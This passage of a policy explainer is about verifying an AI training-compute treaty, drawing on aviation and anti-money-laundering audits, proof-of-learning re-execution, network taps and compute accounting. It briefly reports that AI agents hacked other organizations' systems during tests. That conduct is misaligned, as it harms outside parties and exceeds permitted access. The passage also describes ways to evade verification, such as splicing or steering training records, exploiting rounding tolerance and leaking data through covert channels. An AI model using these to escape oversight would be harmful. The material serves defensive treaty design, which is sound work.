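| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance of license holders | 58.6% | 63.1% |
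| Resolution of safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

States are better at writing rules than at acting on them, and the gap has grown. Over ten years, average scores for law, regulations, authorities, staff and guidance rose by 9.6 points, while those for licensing, surveillance and resolving problems rose by only 3.7. Part of this gap may come from the method, since a state can have a corrected regulation approved without a visit. But the gap is very wide in some places. In ICAO's Western and Central African region, the average score in 2024 was 83 percent for aviation law, above the world average, and 36 percent for resolving safety problems.

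The overall world average reached 69 percent in 2025, according to ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation’s progress and its most urgent challenge*. The weakest areas were still technical staff, surveillance and resolving problems.

Supervision can also get worse. When ICAO compared repeat audits with earlier ones, 50 states had improved, by an average of 21 points, and 39 had declined, by an average of 15. An old score is therefore weak evidence of what a regulator does now. ICAO has not decided whether to set time limits for old results, according to *USOAP Insight* (2026), the audit program's newsletter. The program carried out 20 activities in 2025, and there were 7 postponements. At that rate, it would need almost ten years to reach each of ICAO's 193 member states once.

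Some states improve quickly after a bad result. Nigeria scored 70 percent in 2023 and 91 percent after a follow-up visit in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. But such a visit checks whether the state has corrected defects found earlier, so it is more likely to detect improvement than new lapses elsewhere.

It is harder to show that the audits make flying safer. ICAO credits them, along with better technology and other measures, with helping to reduce fatal accidents. It compares the actual number of accidents with a projection based on the lowest accident rate between 1975 and 1999. Everything that has made flying safer since then contributes to the difference, so the comparison can't isolate the audits' effect.

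### Rating laws and results separately

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, separates rules from practice more sharply. It gives each country it evaluates two sets of ratings, one for technical compliance, which covers the laws and other measures that FATF's 40 Recommendations require, and one for effectiveness, which covers 11 outcomes that those measures should produce. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, FATF used to focus mainly on the laws, but experience showed that having them was not enough.

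An evaluation takes up to 18 months. FATF appoints assessors from a pool of trained national experts, and the assessed country has no say in the choice. The assessors first spend about four months analyzing the country's laws, then decide which risks to focus on. When they visit, the country must prove that its system works. It may comment on the draft report, but the assessors decide what goes into it. FATF's members can overrule a proposed rating only by consensus, and the assessed country has no vote, so its allies can't remove a bad rating if any other member objects. After the members adopt the report, the country must fix its shortcomings. If it makes too little progress, FATF can issue a public warning.

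FATF (2022) summarized the evaluations of 120 countries and found that 76 percent had satisfactory laws and regulations, up from 36 percent in 2012, but only 10 percent had effective systems for supervising banks and other businesses. The 76 percent covers all the recommendations, while the 10 percent covers only supervision. The ratings on anonymous shell companies allow a closer comparison. About 52 percent of countries had adequate rules for identifying who really owns a company, while 9 percent applied them effectively. Even this comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because FATF updated its ratings of laws when countries improved them but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations.

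More recent figures show a similar pattern. A later FATF annual report, quoted in NGM's *About the FATF*, puts technical compliance above 75 percent in all major areas. However, FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* found that 69 percent of assessed jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating and prosecuting terrorist financing and securing convictions for it.

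FATF has responded by giving results more weight in a new round of evaluations. In February, FATF (2026) adopted the evaluations of Austria, Italy and Singapore from this round. Countries now also receive a list of key actions with deadlines, as FATF (2026) announced in June. FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings* still shows laws and effectiveness separately, so readers can see when a country has the laws but does not apply them effectively.

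Assessors also need to revisit a country that has finished its reforms on paper. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023 and had substantially completed them by June 2026, according to FATF's *grey list* of countries under increased monitoring. FATF still wanted assessors to visit and verify that Bulgaria had begun to apply the reforms and was sustaining them.

### Six checks on an AI regulator

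An AI treaty could use the same approach, with six checks on each national regulator. A government could fake a good result on any of them, so auditors would need to know how to spot the signs.

| Check | Evidence | How a government could stage it | What could expose the staging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers | The law, and cases in which the regulator used it | Exempt the leading developer, or require a minister's approval that never comes | A list of every request that a company or minister refused |
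| Technical staff | Qualifications, pay, turnover and training records | Hire people with the right titles who cannot test a model | An inspection that the staff carry out while auditors watch |
| Inspections made | Inspectors' notes, copied logs and visitor records | Arrange short visits to sites that have had weeks to prepare | Visitor records and job logs that do not match the notes |
| Defects found | A list of defects with their severity and date of correction | Report many trivial defects and no serious ones | A second inspection of the same sites |
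| Penalties imposed | Decisions, proof of payment and evidence of changed conduct | Fine small companies, or announce a fine and never collect it | Payment records, and a comparison with how the regulator treats the leading developer |
| Random re-inspection | Access to companies and files that the auditors choose | Leave companies off the list, or warn the ones chosen | Chip-sales and electricity records, and very short notice |

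A regulator's legal powers are the easiest evidence of supervision to check, but the least informative. A law can look strong because nobody has tried to use it against an important company. Auditors should therefore ask for a case in which the regulator demanded something a developer did not want to give.

Technical staff are probably the scarcest resource, since AI companies compete for the same people. Auditors can learn more by watching inspectors work than by counting them. For example, they could ask the national team to reconstruct a training run's FLOP from raw job logs, or to repeat one of a developer's safety tests. ICAO recently trained more than 110 of its auditors for a similar task, with exercises on how to tell whether people meaningfully apply a process or it only exists formally.

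The number of defects a regulator finds is hard to interpret. A regulator may report no defects because its companies are careful or because its inspectors miss problems. Counting penalties doesn't help much, because regulators can only penalize the defects they find. Rewarding a high count would encourage inspectors to report trivial defects, while rewarding a low one would encourage them to overlook serious defects.

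Re-inspection by an international team is the best way to tell whether a regulator reports few violations because companies comply or because its inspections are lax. Suppose a regulator has approved 40 data centers and missed serious defects in 8 of them. If the team picks 10 of the 40 at random, it has a 92 percent chance of including at least one of the 8. Recognizing the defect once there may require more access to the company than the rest of the audit does.

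The team can also estimate how often the national inspectors miss defects. Suppose the sampled sites turn out to have 15 serious defects, of which the national inspectors had recorded 6. Their detection rate is then about 40 percent, so if they reported 12 serious defects in the whole country, the true number may be about 30. This estimate is rough, because with only 15 defects the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 68 percent. It also leaves out any defects that both teams missed, so the true detection rate may be lower. The international team also has to examine records from the same period as the national inspectors did, because a company could introduce or repair a defect between the two visits.

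Sampling companies works less well when a country has only a few large developers. If one of five has a serious defect and the team visits two, it has a 40 percent chance of visiting that company. It would be better to re-inspect all five and sample each company's records, such as those of training jobs, safety tests and incidents.

Auditors should report results on legal powers and staff separately from results on enforcement, as FATF does. If the two were averaged, a government could offset a missing inspection program with well-drafted regulations. The treaty should also require the audited state to prove that it supervises its companies. ICAO and FATF rules do this by giving a bad result to a state that can't produce evidence of supervision. In the pulp mills case, by contrast, Argentina had to prove that Uruguay's supervision was inadequate, and it failed.

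### Certifying jurisdictions instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in August 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would audit states and certify jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI projects. Governments would regulate their own developers, and the organization would check whether their oversight met common standards. The model drew on ICAO, FATF and the International Maritime Organization.

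Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Certified states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could stop exporting specialized chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. Under the proposal, a state might have to adopt both restrictions to be certified.

The main advantage is that the international organization could stay fairly small. National regulators would do most of the inspections, and developers' secrets would mostly stay with their own governments. But if the organization looked only at a regulator's files, it would learn little about how well the regulator actually supervises companies. To find out, it would have to re-inspect a sample of companies itself, so the proposal reduces foreign access to companies without eliminating it.

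Later discussion of new AI institutions has been cautious. In September 2024, the United Nations Secretary-General's advisory body on AI did not recommend creating an agency with powers to monitor and verify, although it thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious and more concentrated. Huw Roberts and colleagues, writing in *International Affairs* the same year, doubted that ambitious new institutions could overcome competition between states and disagreement over priorities, and preferred to strengthen existing ones. These objections apply to new institutions in general and do not show that certifying jurisdictions would work worse than certifying companies.

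The results from aviation and finance suggest that the standard for a certificate would be hard to set and maintain. If FATF had certified countries on their rules about company ownership, 52 percent would have passed if judged on their laws, but only 9 percent if judged on effectiveness. A certificate would mean little if the standard were easy, but a demanding standard might exclude a country whose chips or customers the other members need, and they might then lower the standard for that country. FATF's consensus rule would help prevent this, but only if the members were willing to accept the assessors' judgment.

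Audits may also be too slow. At the pace Anson Ho and colleagues estimated, the computation needed for a given level of performance would fall by almost 80 percent during an 18-month evaluation. A regulator that was watching all the important data centers when the evaluation began could be missing many by the time the report appeared. An AI treaty would need shorter evaluations, continuous reporting of inspections and an expiry date on every certificate.

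The treaty must also establish which state is responsible for a company that is based in one country and trains its models in another. The state that hosts the data center can inspect the chips, while the company's home state can more easily question its executives. If each state could claim that the other was responsible, neither would supervise the training. The simplest solution is for the host state to supervise the computing and the home state to supervise the company's reports and risk assessments.

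### The European Commission's record

The European Commission's supervision of general-purpose models is a useful test of these checks. Since August 2026, the Commission has had strong legal powers, including the power to fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, these powers may not cover models still in internal testing.

The information requests that the AI Office sent the same month are evidence of vigilance, but they don't amount to inspections because the company writes the answers. An auditor would want to know how many answers the office checked against job logs or by running the model itself, and would have to establish whether it had enough staff who could do this.

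On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other organizations' systems during tests. Opening an investigation would be further evidence of vigilance, but the Commission would not yet have found a defect or imposed a penalty. Because the companies disclosed these incidents themselves, investigating them would not show that the Commission could discover an incident that a company had kept quiet.

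It would be unfair to expect a record of completed cases after four months. FATF attributes many low effectiveness ratings to governments not yet having had time to put their policies into practice. The auditor could record that it is too early to judge and set a date to look again. By then, the Commission should be able to show at least one case that it followed from a suspected defect to a correction or penalty, and some evidence that it verified the correction.

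The Commission's record is also an imperfect guide to how states would supervise their own companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, so the Commission has less to lose by investigating them than the US government would. Its treatment of a European developer such as Mistral would be a better test of its impartiality. Outsiders can't yet make that comparison for the information requests, because the Commission has not published the full list of recipients. An auditor of the United States would also have to decide how to count enforcement by an individual US state, such as California's suit against OpenAI.

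### When the state is the violator

All of these checks are designed for a government that may be negligent but isn't itself breaking the treaty. They don't work if an army or intelligence agency carries out the forbidden training run, or if the government tells a company to do it. Under the international law of state responsibility, the acts of government bodies are the state's own, and so are the acts of a company working under the state's instructions. If the treaty bans the run, the state has therefore broken the ban itself, however much effort it made to control others.

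The national regulator provides little useful evidence in this case because it belongs to the government under suspicion. Even competent, honest inspectors may have orders to stay away from certain buildings. The government could let foreign auditors accompany them everywhere else and still score very well on supervising its private companies.

Existing audits mostly do not address this problem. The Chicago Convention, the treaty behind ICAO's work, does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and the proposal by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. A government could exploit such a boundary by disguising a state program as a civilian one. After joining the treaty that bans biological weapons, for example, the Soviet Union ran much of its secret weapons program through Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise.

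A verifier may find it easier to prove that a government knew about a violation than that it ordered one. In 1946, two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The ICJ could not establish who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because they could not have been laid without Albania's knowledge and Albania had failed to warn approaching ships. In its climate opinion, the ICJ cited the judgment for the rule that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory against the rights of other states.

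A government could not easily claim ignorance of a data center with 100,000 H100s, whose chips alone draw about 70 megawatts. But it might not know what the chips were computing. A claim of ignorance is therefore less plausible from a state that hides a data center than from one that hosts a forbidden run in a declared data center.

The treaty can reveal the limits of national supervision. It could require each government to list every large data center that its regulator may not enter and the number of chips inside, even if the government keeps the center's purpose secret. Leaving one off the list would itself be a breach, as it is with undeclared data centers. Foreign auditors could also ask the regulator's staff, in private, whether anyone had ever turned them away from a site. Neither measure would establish what the chips in an exempt data center had done. For that, the verifier would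 need evidence from the computation itself or from the hardware and its power supply.

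## Checking that a declared training run is as described

Suppose a developer declares that it trained a model with 800 billion parameters on 20.8 trillion tokens. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens puts the run at about 10^26 FLOP. The verifier has to find out whether the developer's chips did this computation, on this data, and produced this model. In the three jurisdictions that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviewed, the rules relied on companies' self-reported figures, and no regulator had an independent technical way to check them.

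### Estimating the size of a run in two ways

The verifier can also work out the size of the run from the chips. An H100 that achieves 40 percent of its peak speed, the share that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) assumes for large runs, does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second. If the run lasted 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, it needed

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

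Now suppose the treaty caps training runs at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and the developer declares only 10 trillion tokens. The model-based estimate falls to 4.8 × 10^25, just under the cap. But inspectors can count the 29,000 chips, and the electricity supplier knows they ran for 100 days. To make the estimate based on chips and running time match, the developer has to claim that its chips achieved only 19 percent of their peak performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, lists checking that the two estimates agree as one possible way to verify a declaration.

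The verifier can then test the suspicious number by running the declared code on a few hundred chips of the same type. If these chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed, the developer must explain why the original run was only half as efficient. There may be a good explanation, because 29,000 chips lose more time to breakdowns and waiting for each other than a few hundred do.

A verifier that assumes a typical efficiency could be badly wrong. The technical report *Thomson* (2026) applies the EU's hardware formula to its developers' own models, using efficiencies measured separately for each stage of training. It estimates that training the larger model took 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30 percent efficiency throughout. One stage ran at 85 percent. An unintentional error of this size is as large as the deliberate misstatement in the example above.

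The declared figure for training computation can also differ from a verifier's figure because the two are counted differently. Chips often repeat some calculations during training to save memory. The European Commission's guidelines leave these repeats out, but a counter on the chip would include them. Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, so putting the full number into the formula would overstate its training computation about 18-fold.

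Even if the estimates match perfectly, they show only the size of the run. The developer could have used the same chips for the same number of days to train a different model on forbidden data.

### Repeating parts of the run

To check what the chips computed, the verifier can use re-execution. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the basic idea in 2021 under the name "proof-of-learning". In 2023 Yonadav Shavit developed it into a scheme for checking rules on large training runs, and Dami Choi and colleagues worked out how a developer might fake the records and how a verifier might notice. The procedure has four steps:

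1. **Commit.** During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model's parameters and of the running totals that the training algorithm carries from one step to the next. It gives the verifier hashes of every checkpoint, of the training data in the order used, and of the code. The hashes commit the developer without revealing the contents.
2. **Draw.** Only then does the verifier choose some pairs of neighboring checkpoints at random.
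3. **Repeat.** A trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides guard, loads the earlier checkpoint of each pair and runs the declared code on the declared data.
4. **Compare.** The verifier checks whether the result matches the later checkpoint within an agreed tolerance.

A verifier can reproduce a short stretch of training from a recorded starting point, apart from rounding errors. It cannot check the run by training the model again from scratch and comparing the results because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two valid runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different parameters.

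The amount of computation the verifier must repeat depends on how often the developer saves a checkpoint. With one an hour, the 100-day run has 2,400 segments. If 5 percent of them are false, the verifier needs to repeat 59 to have a 95 percent chance of drawing a false one. Those 59 segments are 2.5 percent of the run and would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 71 days. With a checkpoint every six minutes, 59 segments would take the cluster only a week, but the developer would have to store 24,000 checkpoints of roughly 10 terabytes each. It could instead keep only the hashes of most checkpoints and recreate the chosen ones on request, but the hashes would match only if it reproduced every bit.

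Scher and Thiergart note that partial re-running can verify practically any property of a training run, including the model's architecture, its settings and its data, because the trusted cluster receives the complete record.

*OVIG* (2026) proposes much the same steps for companies that buy training from others. A committee repeats random parts of the training, and the provider gets paid only if every repeated part passes. A party declaring a run under a treaty has more ways to cheat than this provider, because it chooses everything, whereas the provider cannot choose the code or the data in a training task written by the customer.

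### Why the same computation gives different numbers

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and the same happens when it adds the other 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds it to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of products in parallel, and it may group them differently when the software, the type of chip or the number of inputs changes.

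Because of these differences, the verifier has to accept some tolerance, which a cheat can exploit. Suppose honest repeats of a segment differ by up to 0.01 percent, so the verifier accepts anything within that range. A developer that shifted the parameters by 0.01 percent in the same direction in each of 2,400 segments could move them by up to 24 percent in total and pass every check. The verifier could look for such a pattern, since honest rounding errors should not keep going in the same direction, but a developer caught this way could still blame rounding. The verifier could also tighten the tolerance, but if it went too far, it would accuse honest developers.

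Most of this variation is predictable. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested a range of open models with standard, unmodified software for running them. Repeated runs matched in every bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format, the way of splitting the model across chips and the number of inputs each chip handled at once stayed the same. They matched even on separate chips rented from two cloud companies. The only randomness came from a few routines for compressed models, in which parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Switching to another routine removed it.

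Developers could therefore log the few facts that determine the rounding. Most of these stay fixed while a model is running, but the number of inputs processed together can change, so logging it takes one extra whole number per pass through the model. With this information, Cankaya's emulator, a program that runs on ordinary processors, predicted the exact results of calculations on four types of Nvidia chip. The rounding errors can then be used as evidence of what a developer ran, because secretly using different software or processing extra inputs would usually change them.

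Emulation is slow, however. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that it takes about 10,000 times as much computing as the original computation, so a verifier could emulate short samples but would need real chips to rerun an hour of work by thousands of chips. Developers can also use software that always adds numbers in the same order. A version from Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 slowed models by about 20 percent, but DeepSeek has since reported minimal slowdown with its own, according to Cankaya.

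These tests concern running a finished model. Training also involves computing corrections to the parameters and adding them up across thousands of chips, so the order can vary in more places. Baker and colleagues report that in experiments by Choi and colleagues, random variation between repeats was small compared with the signs of cheating. This is encouraging, but the experiments were limited. Until someone shows exact repetition for a very large run, a treaty would need to allow a tolerance for small differences between repeats.

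### Records that describe a run that never happened

A developer could train a model on forbidden data and then construct a clean record that ends with the same model. Choi and colleagues therefore distinguished two things a verifier must establish. Running the declared code has to give the declared results, and it must be impractical to produce such a record without actually doing the declared training. Re-execution tests only whether the code gives the results. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to fake a record that passes:

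- **Splicing.** The developer joins the beginning of one run to the end of another. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join, and a verifier that repeats 59 of 2,400 segments has only a 2.5 percent chance of drawing it. The remedy is to run cheap tests on all the segments. For example, the parameters should not jump suddenly between checkpoints, and a model should do unusually well on the data it has just trained on.
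- **Steering.** The developer picks a starting point, or an order for the data, that leads to the model it wants. It can't do this if an unpredictable random number determines both.
- **Rigged code.** The "training" program copies in finished parameters hidden in the data. The verifier can require code with the standard structure of a training program and calculate some of the corrections with its own software.

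The defense against steering doesn't fully work for reinforcement learning. The model often generates its own training data during training, so nobody can shuffle that data beforehand. The verifier would also have to check how the model produced the data, by repeating samples of that work.

A developer might also exaggerate how much computation a declared run needed, to free some of its chips for secret work. For example, it could claim to have done the same work twice, or pad the code with calculations it never carried out. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the declarations for duplicates, checking the code for unused calculations, and reproducing intermediate results as well as final ones. They expect padded code to be the hardest to catch.

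All these defenses respond to attacks that researchers have thought of. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone may find a new attack, and they want a method with a theoretical guarantee. For now, a successful re-execution is strong evidence that a careless or moderately determined developer told the truth, but weaker evidence that a government did if it spent a year practicing on a copy of the verifier's system.

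### Evidence from chips, cables and power meters

Re-execution starts from files that the declaring party supplies. To connect those files to particular machines, the verifier needs evidence from the data center.

| Source | What it can show | What the verifier must trust | Fit with existing chips | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and model a chip used | The chip's designer, manufacturer and supply chain | Only chips that have the features, and some flaws cannot be repaired | On sale, but probably not secure against a government |
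| Taps on network cables | What data passed between machines, and when | The tap, and that no data went around it | Good between servers, poor between individual chips | Ordinary taps are on sale, but versions secure against governments are not |
| Power and other sensors | When chips were working, and roughly how hard | The meter, and that there is no hidden power supply | Good | Meters are on sale, but their readings are hard to interpret |

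**Security features** could provide the most detailed evidence. One of them, secure boot, ensures that a chip starts only with approved system software. That software could record what the chip does and sign a certificate stating, for example, that certain code and data produced a certain model. In Shavit's less demanding scheme, each chip would occasionally save a hash of the part of the model in its memory, and the verifier would check that the declared run passed through exactly those states. In June 2025, Scher and Thiergart thought such logging was one to five years away.

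The main difficulty is that the chip being checked also produces the evidence. Baker and colleagues cite a poor security record across the industry. Intel reported that researchers had found 55 weaknesses in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind in 2024. A hardware flaw may require the owner to replace the chip. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A rival government would also have to believe that neither the designer nor the factory had added a back door.

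**Network taps** copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges already use them, and Deutsche Börse's Frankfurt installation has 60 devices for tapping and recording traffic. But the links between individual AI chips carry around a terabyte per second, and manufacturers often build them into the same package as the chips, so tapping them would mean redesigning the hardware. Links between servers are easier to reach, but they still carry about 100 gigabytes per second. That is enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap has to record samples or hashes instead of everything. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that using such recordings to establish that a cluster had run only the declared code was an unsolved problem. If the traffic is encrypted, the verifier's equipment also needs the keys.

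**Power meters** are the simplest of the three. They can confirm when a run started, how long it lasted and how many chips took part, which is most of what the hardware-based estimate needs. They cannot directly measure the remaining input, the share of peak speed the chips achieved, because power use also depends on the type of calculation, the movement of data and the temperature. According to Baker and colleagues, that share can range from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the workload. A verifier could compare the pattern of power use over time with that of the same program on a trusted cluster. But a developer might be able to imitate the pattern with different work, and training two models of the same size on different data would produce similar patterns.

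The three sources fail in different ways, so they are more useful together. A developer that broke into its own chips to forge certificates would still have to make the network traffic and power use match. Even so, Baker and colleagues expected that the technical methods could still be evaded until research had made substantial progress.

### A design for governments that trust none of each other's chips

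The most detailed current design relies mainly on network taps. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that two governments with the world's best hackers are checking each other. Each could work with all its companies to cheat and use inspections to steal the other's models. The design depends on a cheating government's need to stay hidden. A government that wants to remain in the treaty can't keep trying attacks until one works, as an open attacker could, because it fails if the verifier catches it once.

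Each side uses its own computers and compares the results, so neither has to trust a chip that the other made. Both sides need to inspect only simple parts without any logic, such as the glass splitters that send the same light signal down two fibers. According to Cankaya, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

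The data center's owner groups its AI chips into units, and taps cover the cables through which each unit exchanges data with the outside. Recording then works as follows:

1. The tap calculates hashes of all the data that passes, without interpreting any of it.
2. The hashes leave the tap through a fiber that the owner also monitors. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the data, to make sure that the tap sends nothing else.
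3. The owner's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself, and can change the timing to remove messages hidden there.
4. The verifier stores the hashes. The owner keeps the data, along with a list of the work to which each part belongs.

Perhaps months later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The owner takes the matching data into an evaluation room, which is inside its own data center but has no connection to the outside. At least three separate sets of computers, one trusted by the owner, one by the verifier and one by a third party, check that the data fit the hashes and repeat the computation. They release a result only if they all agree. If they find no problem, the result can be just a list of the hashes checked.

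Repeating the work takes fast AI chips, which may themselves be compromised. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer sends one of these chips the inputs but not the answer that the owner declared, so a compromised chip can't simply return that answer and has to do the calculation.

The owner fails the check if it cannot produce the data for a hash. If the repeated computation gives a different result, the owner may have lied about the work or its settings, or the equipment may be faulty. If the computers' results differ from each other, the computers release nothing and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves the rules for such an investigation to the governments, although those rules would determine whether a mismatch led to a repair or a diplomatic crisis.

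#### Protecting the owner's secrets

Confidential data never leaves the building, even encrypted, but the verifier's own computers process it in the evaluation room and could leak information, for example through radio waves or the power line. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep hidden signals below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a model with 800 billion one-byte parameters would take about 200 years to leak, but a ten-page description of a new training method would take only minutes. The evaluation room therefore needs much stricter protection than the rest of the data center. Such protection is more practical there because the room may hold only three racks of equipment.

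The verifier's computers could also leak information one bit at a time by deliberately producing a wrong result, since the missing report is a signal. The two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate before suspecting espionage.

#### How far the design has come

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built the full system, but some of the parts exist. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap whose hashes are double-checked by processors from both sides. The tap is meant only to produce raw evidence of what chips did, and judging whether that work was allowed is a separate task.

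The design is also less advanced for training than for running finished models. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, and the tap then records mostly questions and answers. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips that constantly exchange parameter updates. The verifier would have to either treat the whole cluster as one unit and record only what enters and leaves it, or tap the much faster cables inside. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light in such cables without disrupting the traffic. If the verifier treated the cluster as one unit, the tap would record the training data going in and the checkpoints coming out. The verifier could then use those checkpoints for re-execution without relying on the developer's word that they came from that cluster.

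### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Cryptography might one day make the evaluation room unnecessary. With a zero-knowledge proof, the declaring party can convince the verifier that a particular program produced a given output from given inputs, without revealing the private data. The verifier would receive a proof for each computation it chose to check, and its own computers would never handle the model.

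Producing a proof is still slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The same chip, running at 40 percent of its peak speed, could do the pass itself in less than half a second, so the proof takes roughly 2,000 times as long.

Random sampling makes it practical to check how companies use finished models, because only some computations need proofs. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 chips that serve a model of this size. If the company set aside 100 of those chips for proofs, it could produce about 11,000 a day. If the verifier chose the computations at random and every proof succeeded, it could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.03 percent of the day's work was false.

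Training is harder to prove because each step is large. Suppose the 10^26 FLOP run processed 16 million tokens per step, and that proofs of training also took 2,000 times as long as the work itself. A cluster of 1,000 H100s would take four or five days to prove one step and almost nine months to prove 59. The same cluster could repeat those 59 steps in about three hours.

Zero-knowledge proofs work with whole numbers, and reproducing a chip's exact rounding inside a proof is an open problem. The standard systems hide a model's parameters but reveal its architecture, which developers may also want to keep secret. Cankaya therefore keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second plan, to replace the guarded room if they become practical.

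## Accounting for all the computing in known data centers

Re-execution could confirm every detail of a 100-day run on 29,000 chips and still leave most of the data center unexamined. If the building holds 100,000 H100s, that run took about 8 percent of the year's chip time, and the operator could have fitted eleven more like it into the rest. To rule this out, the verifier needs a balance for the whole building:

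unexplained remainder = (chips × time × achievable speed) − declared work − idle time.

If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, 100,000 of them could do 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP of training in a year. The hypothetical account below converts all chip time into the FLOP of training the chips could have done in that time.

| Entry | Training equivalent (FLOP) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity for the year | 12.6 × 10^26 | 100% |
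| Declared training | 5.0 × 10^26 | 40% |
| Declared service to customers | 4.5 × 10^26 | 36% |
| Confirmed idle time | 2.5 × 10^26 | 20% |
| Unexplained remainder | 0.6 × 10^26 | 5% |

The remainder is too small for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Scher and Thiergart write that a data center's operator has to show this, that too few unverified chip-hours are left for a violation. The argument fails if another entry is wrong. For example, if the operator had overstated the computing used to serve customers by 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true remainder would be large enough for the run.

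### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear inspectors use a similar balance in plants that handle plutonium as a powder or liquid. They take the stock at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with the stock they measure at the end. They call the difference material unaccounted for. It is rarely exactly zero, even when no one has diverted any plutonium, because every measurement has an error and some material sticks to the pipes. Inspectors therefore check whether the difference is larger than measurement errors would explain.

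In a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects to measure the plutonium with a standard error of about 1 percent. If the plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the standard error is 80 kilograms, or ten times the agency's significant quantity. For inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the diversion has to be about 3.3 times the standard error, or 264 kilograms. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras, which don't depend on measuring the plutonium.

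Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often responds to an ambiguous finding by measuring a plant's whole inventory again. Computing is harder to account for in this respect, because a verifier can recount chips but cannot measure afterwards what they did. It therefore has to install its meters and recorders beforehand.

### The million-chip example

A country with one million H100-equivalents could do about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP of training in a year. If a treaty capped training runs at 10^26 FLOP, a verifier could account for 99 percent of that computing and still be unable to rule out a violation, because the remaining 1 percent would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

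This is a realistic size for a country. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to China. The treaty proposals it compares set caps between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The table gives the share of yearly capacity that a single run at the cap would use. The unexplained remainder has to be smaller than that share.

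| H100-equivalents | Cap of 10^25 | Cap of 10^26 | Cap of 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.8% | 8% | 79% |
| 1 million | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |
| 10 million | 0.008% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A tenfold increase in chips makes a cap as much harder to check as a tenfold cut in the cap would. A treaty with a fixed cap therefore becomes harder to check every time a party opens a data center, even if the party complies.

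The table also overstates what the verifier could detect, because it treats the error as a fixed margin. If 1 percent is the standard error, as in the plutonium plant, the smallest hidden run the verifier could reliably detect among a million chips is about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. To detect a run of 10^26 FLOP just as reliably, the verifier would need a standard error of about 0.24 percent. The 6 percent error that Dean and Larsen estimated for audited company disclosures would be large enough to hide seven runs of 10^26 FLOP.

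More frequent balances make short runs easier to detect. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take up almost 10 percent of a million-chip country's monthly capacity if completed within one month, but only 0.8 percent of each month's capacity if spread over a year. Random errors partly cancel out over the year, so twelve monthly balances with independent errors of 1 percent give a yearly error of about 0.3 percent. But if the verifier has assumed the wrong speed for the chips, the error is the same every month and does not cancel out.

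Accounting alone is therefore a poor check on a cap far below a country's total capacity. It works better for limits that grow with capacity, such as a rule that no more than a third of a country's chip time may go to training. For a small fixed cap, the verifier has to reduce the amount of computing left unaccounted for or show that the chips involved could not have been used for training.

### Counting chips and estimating their speed

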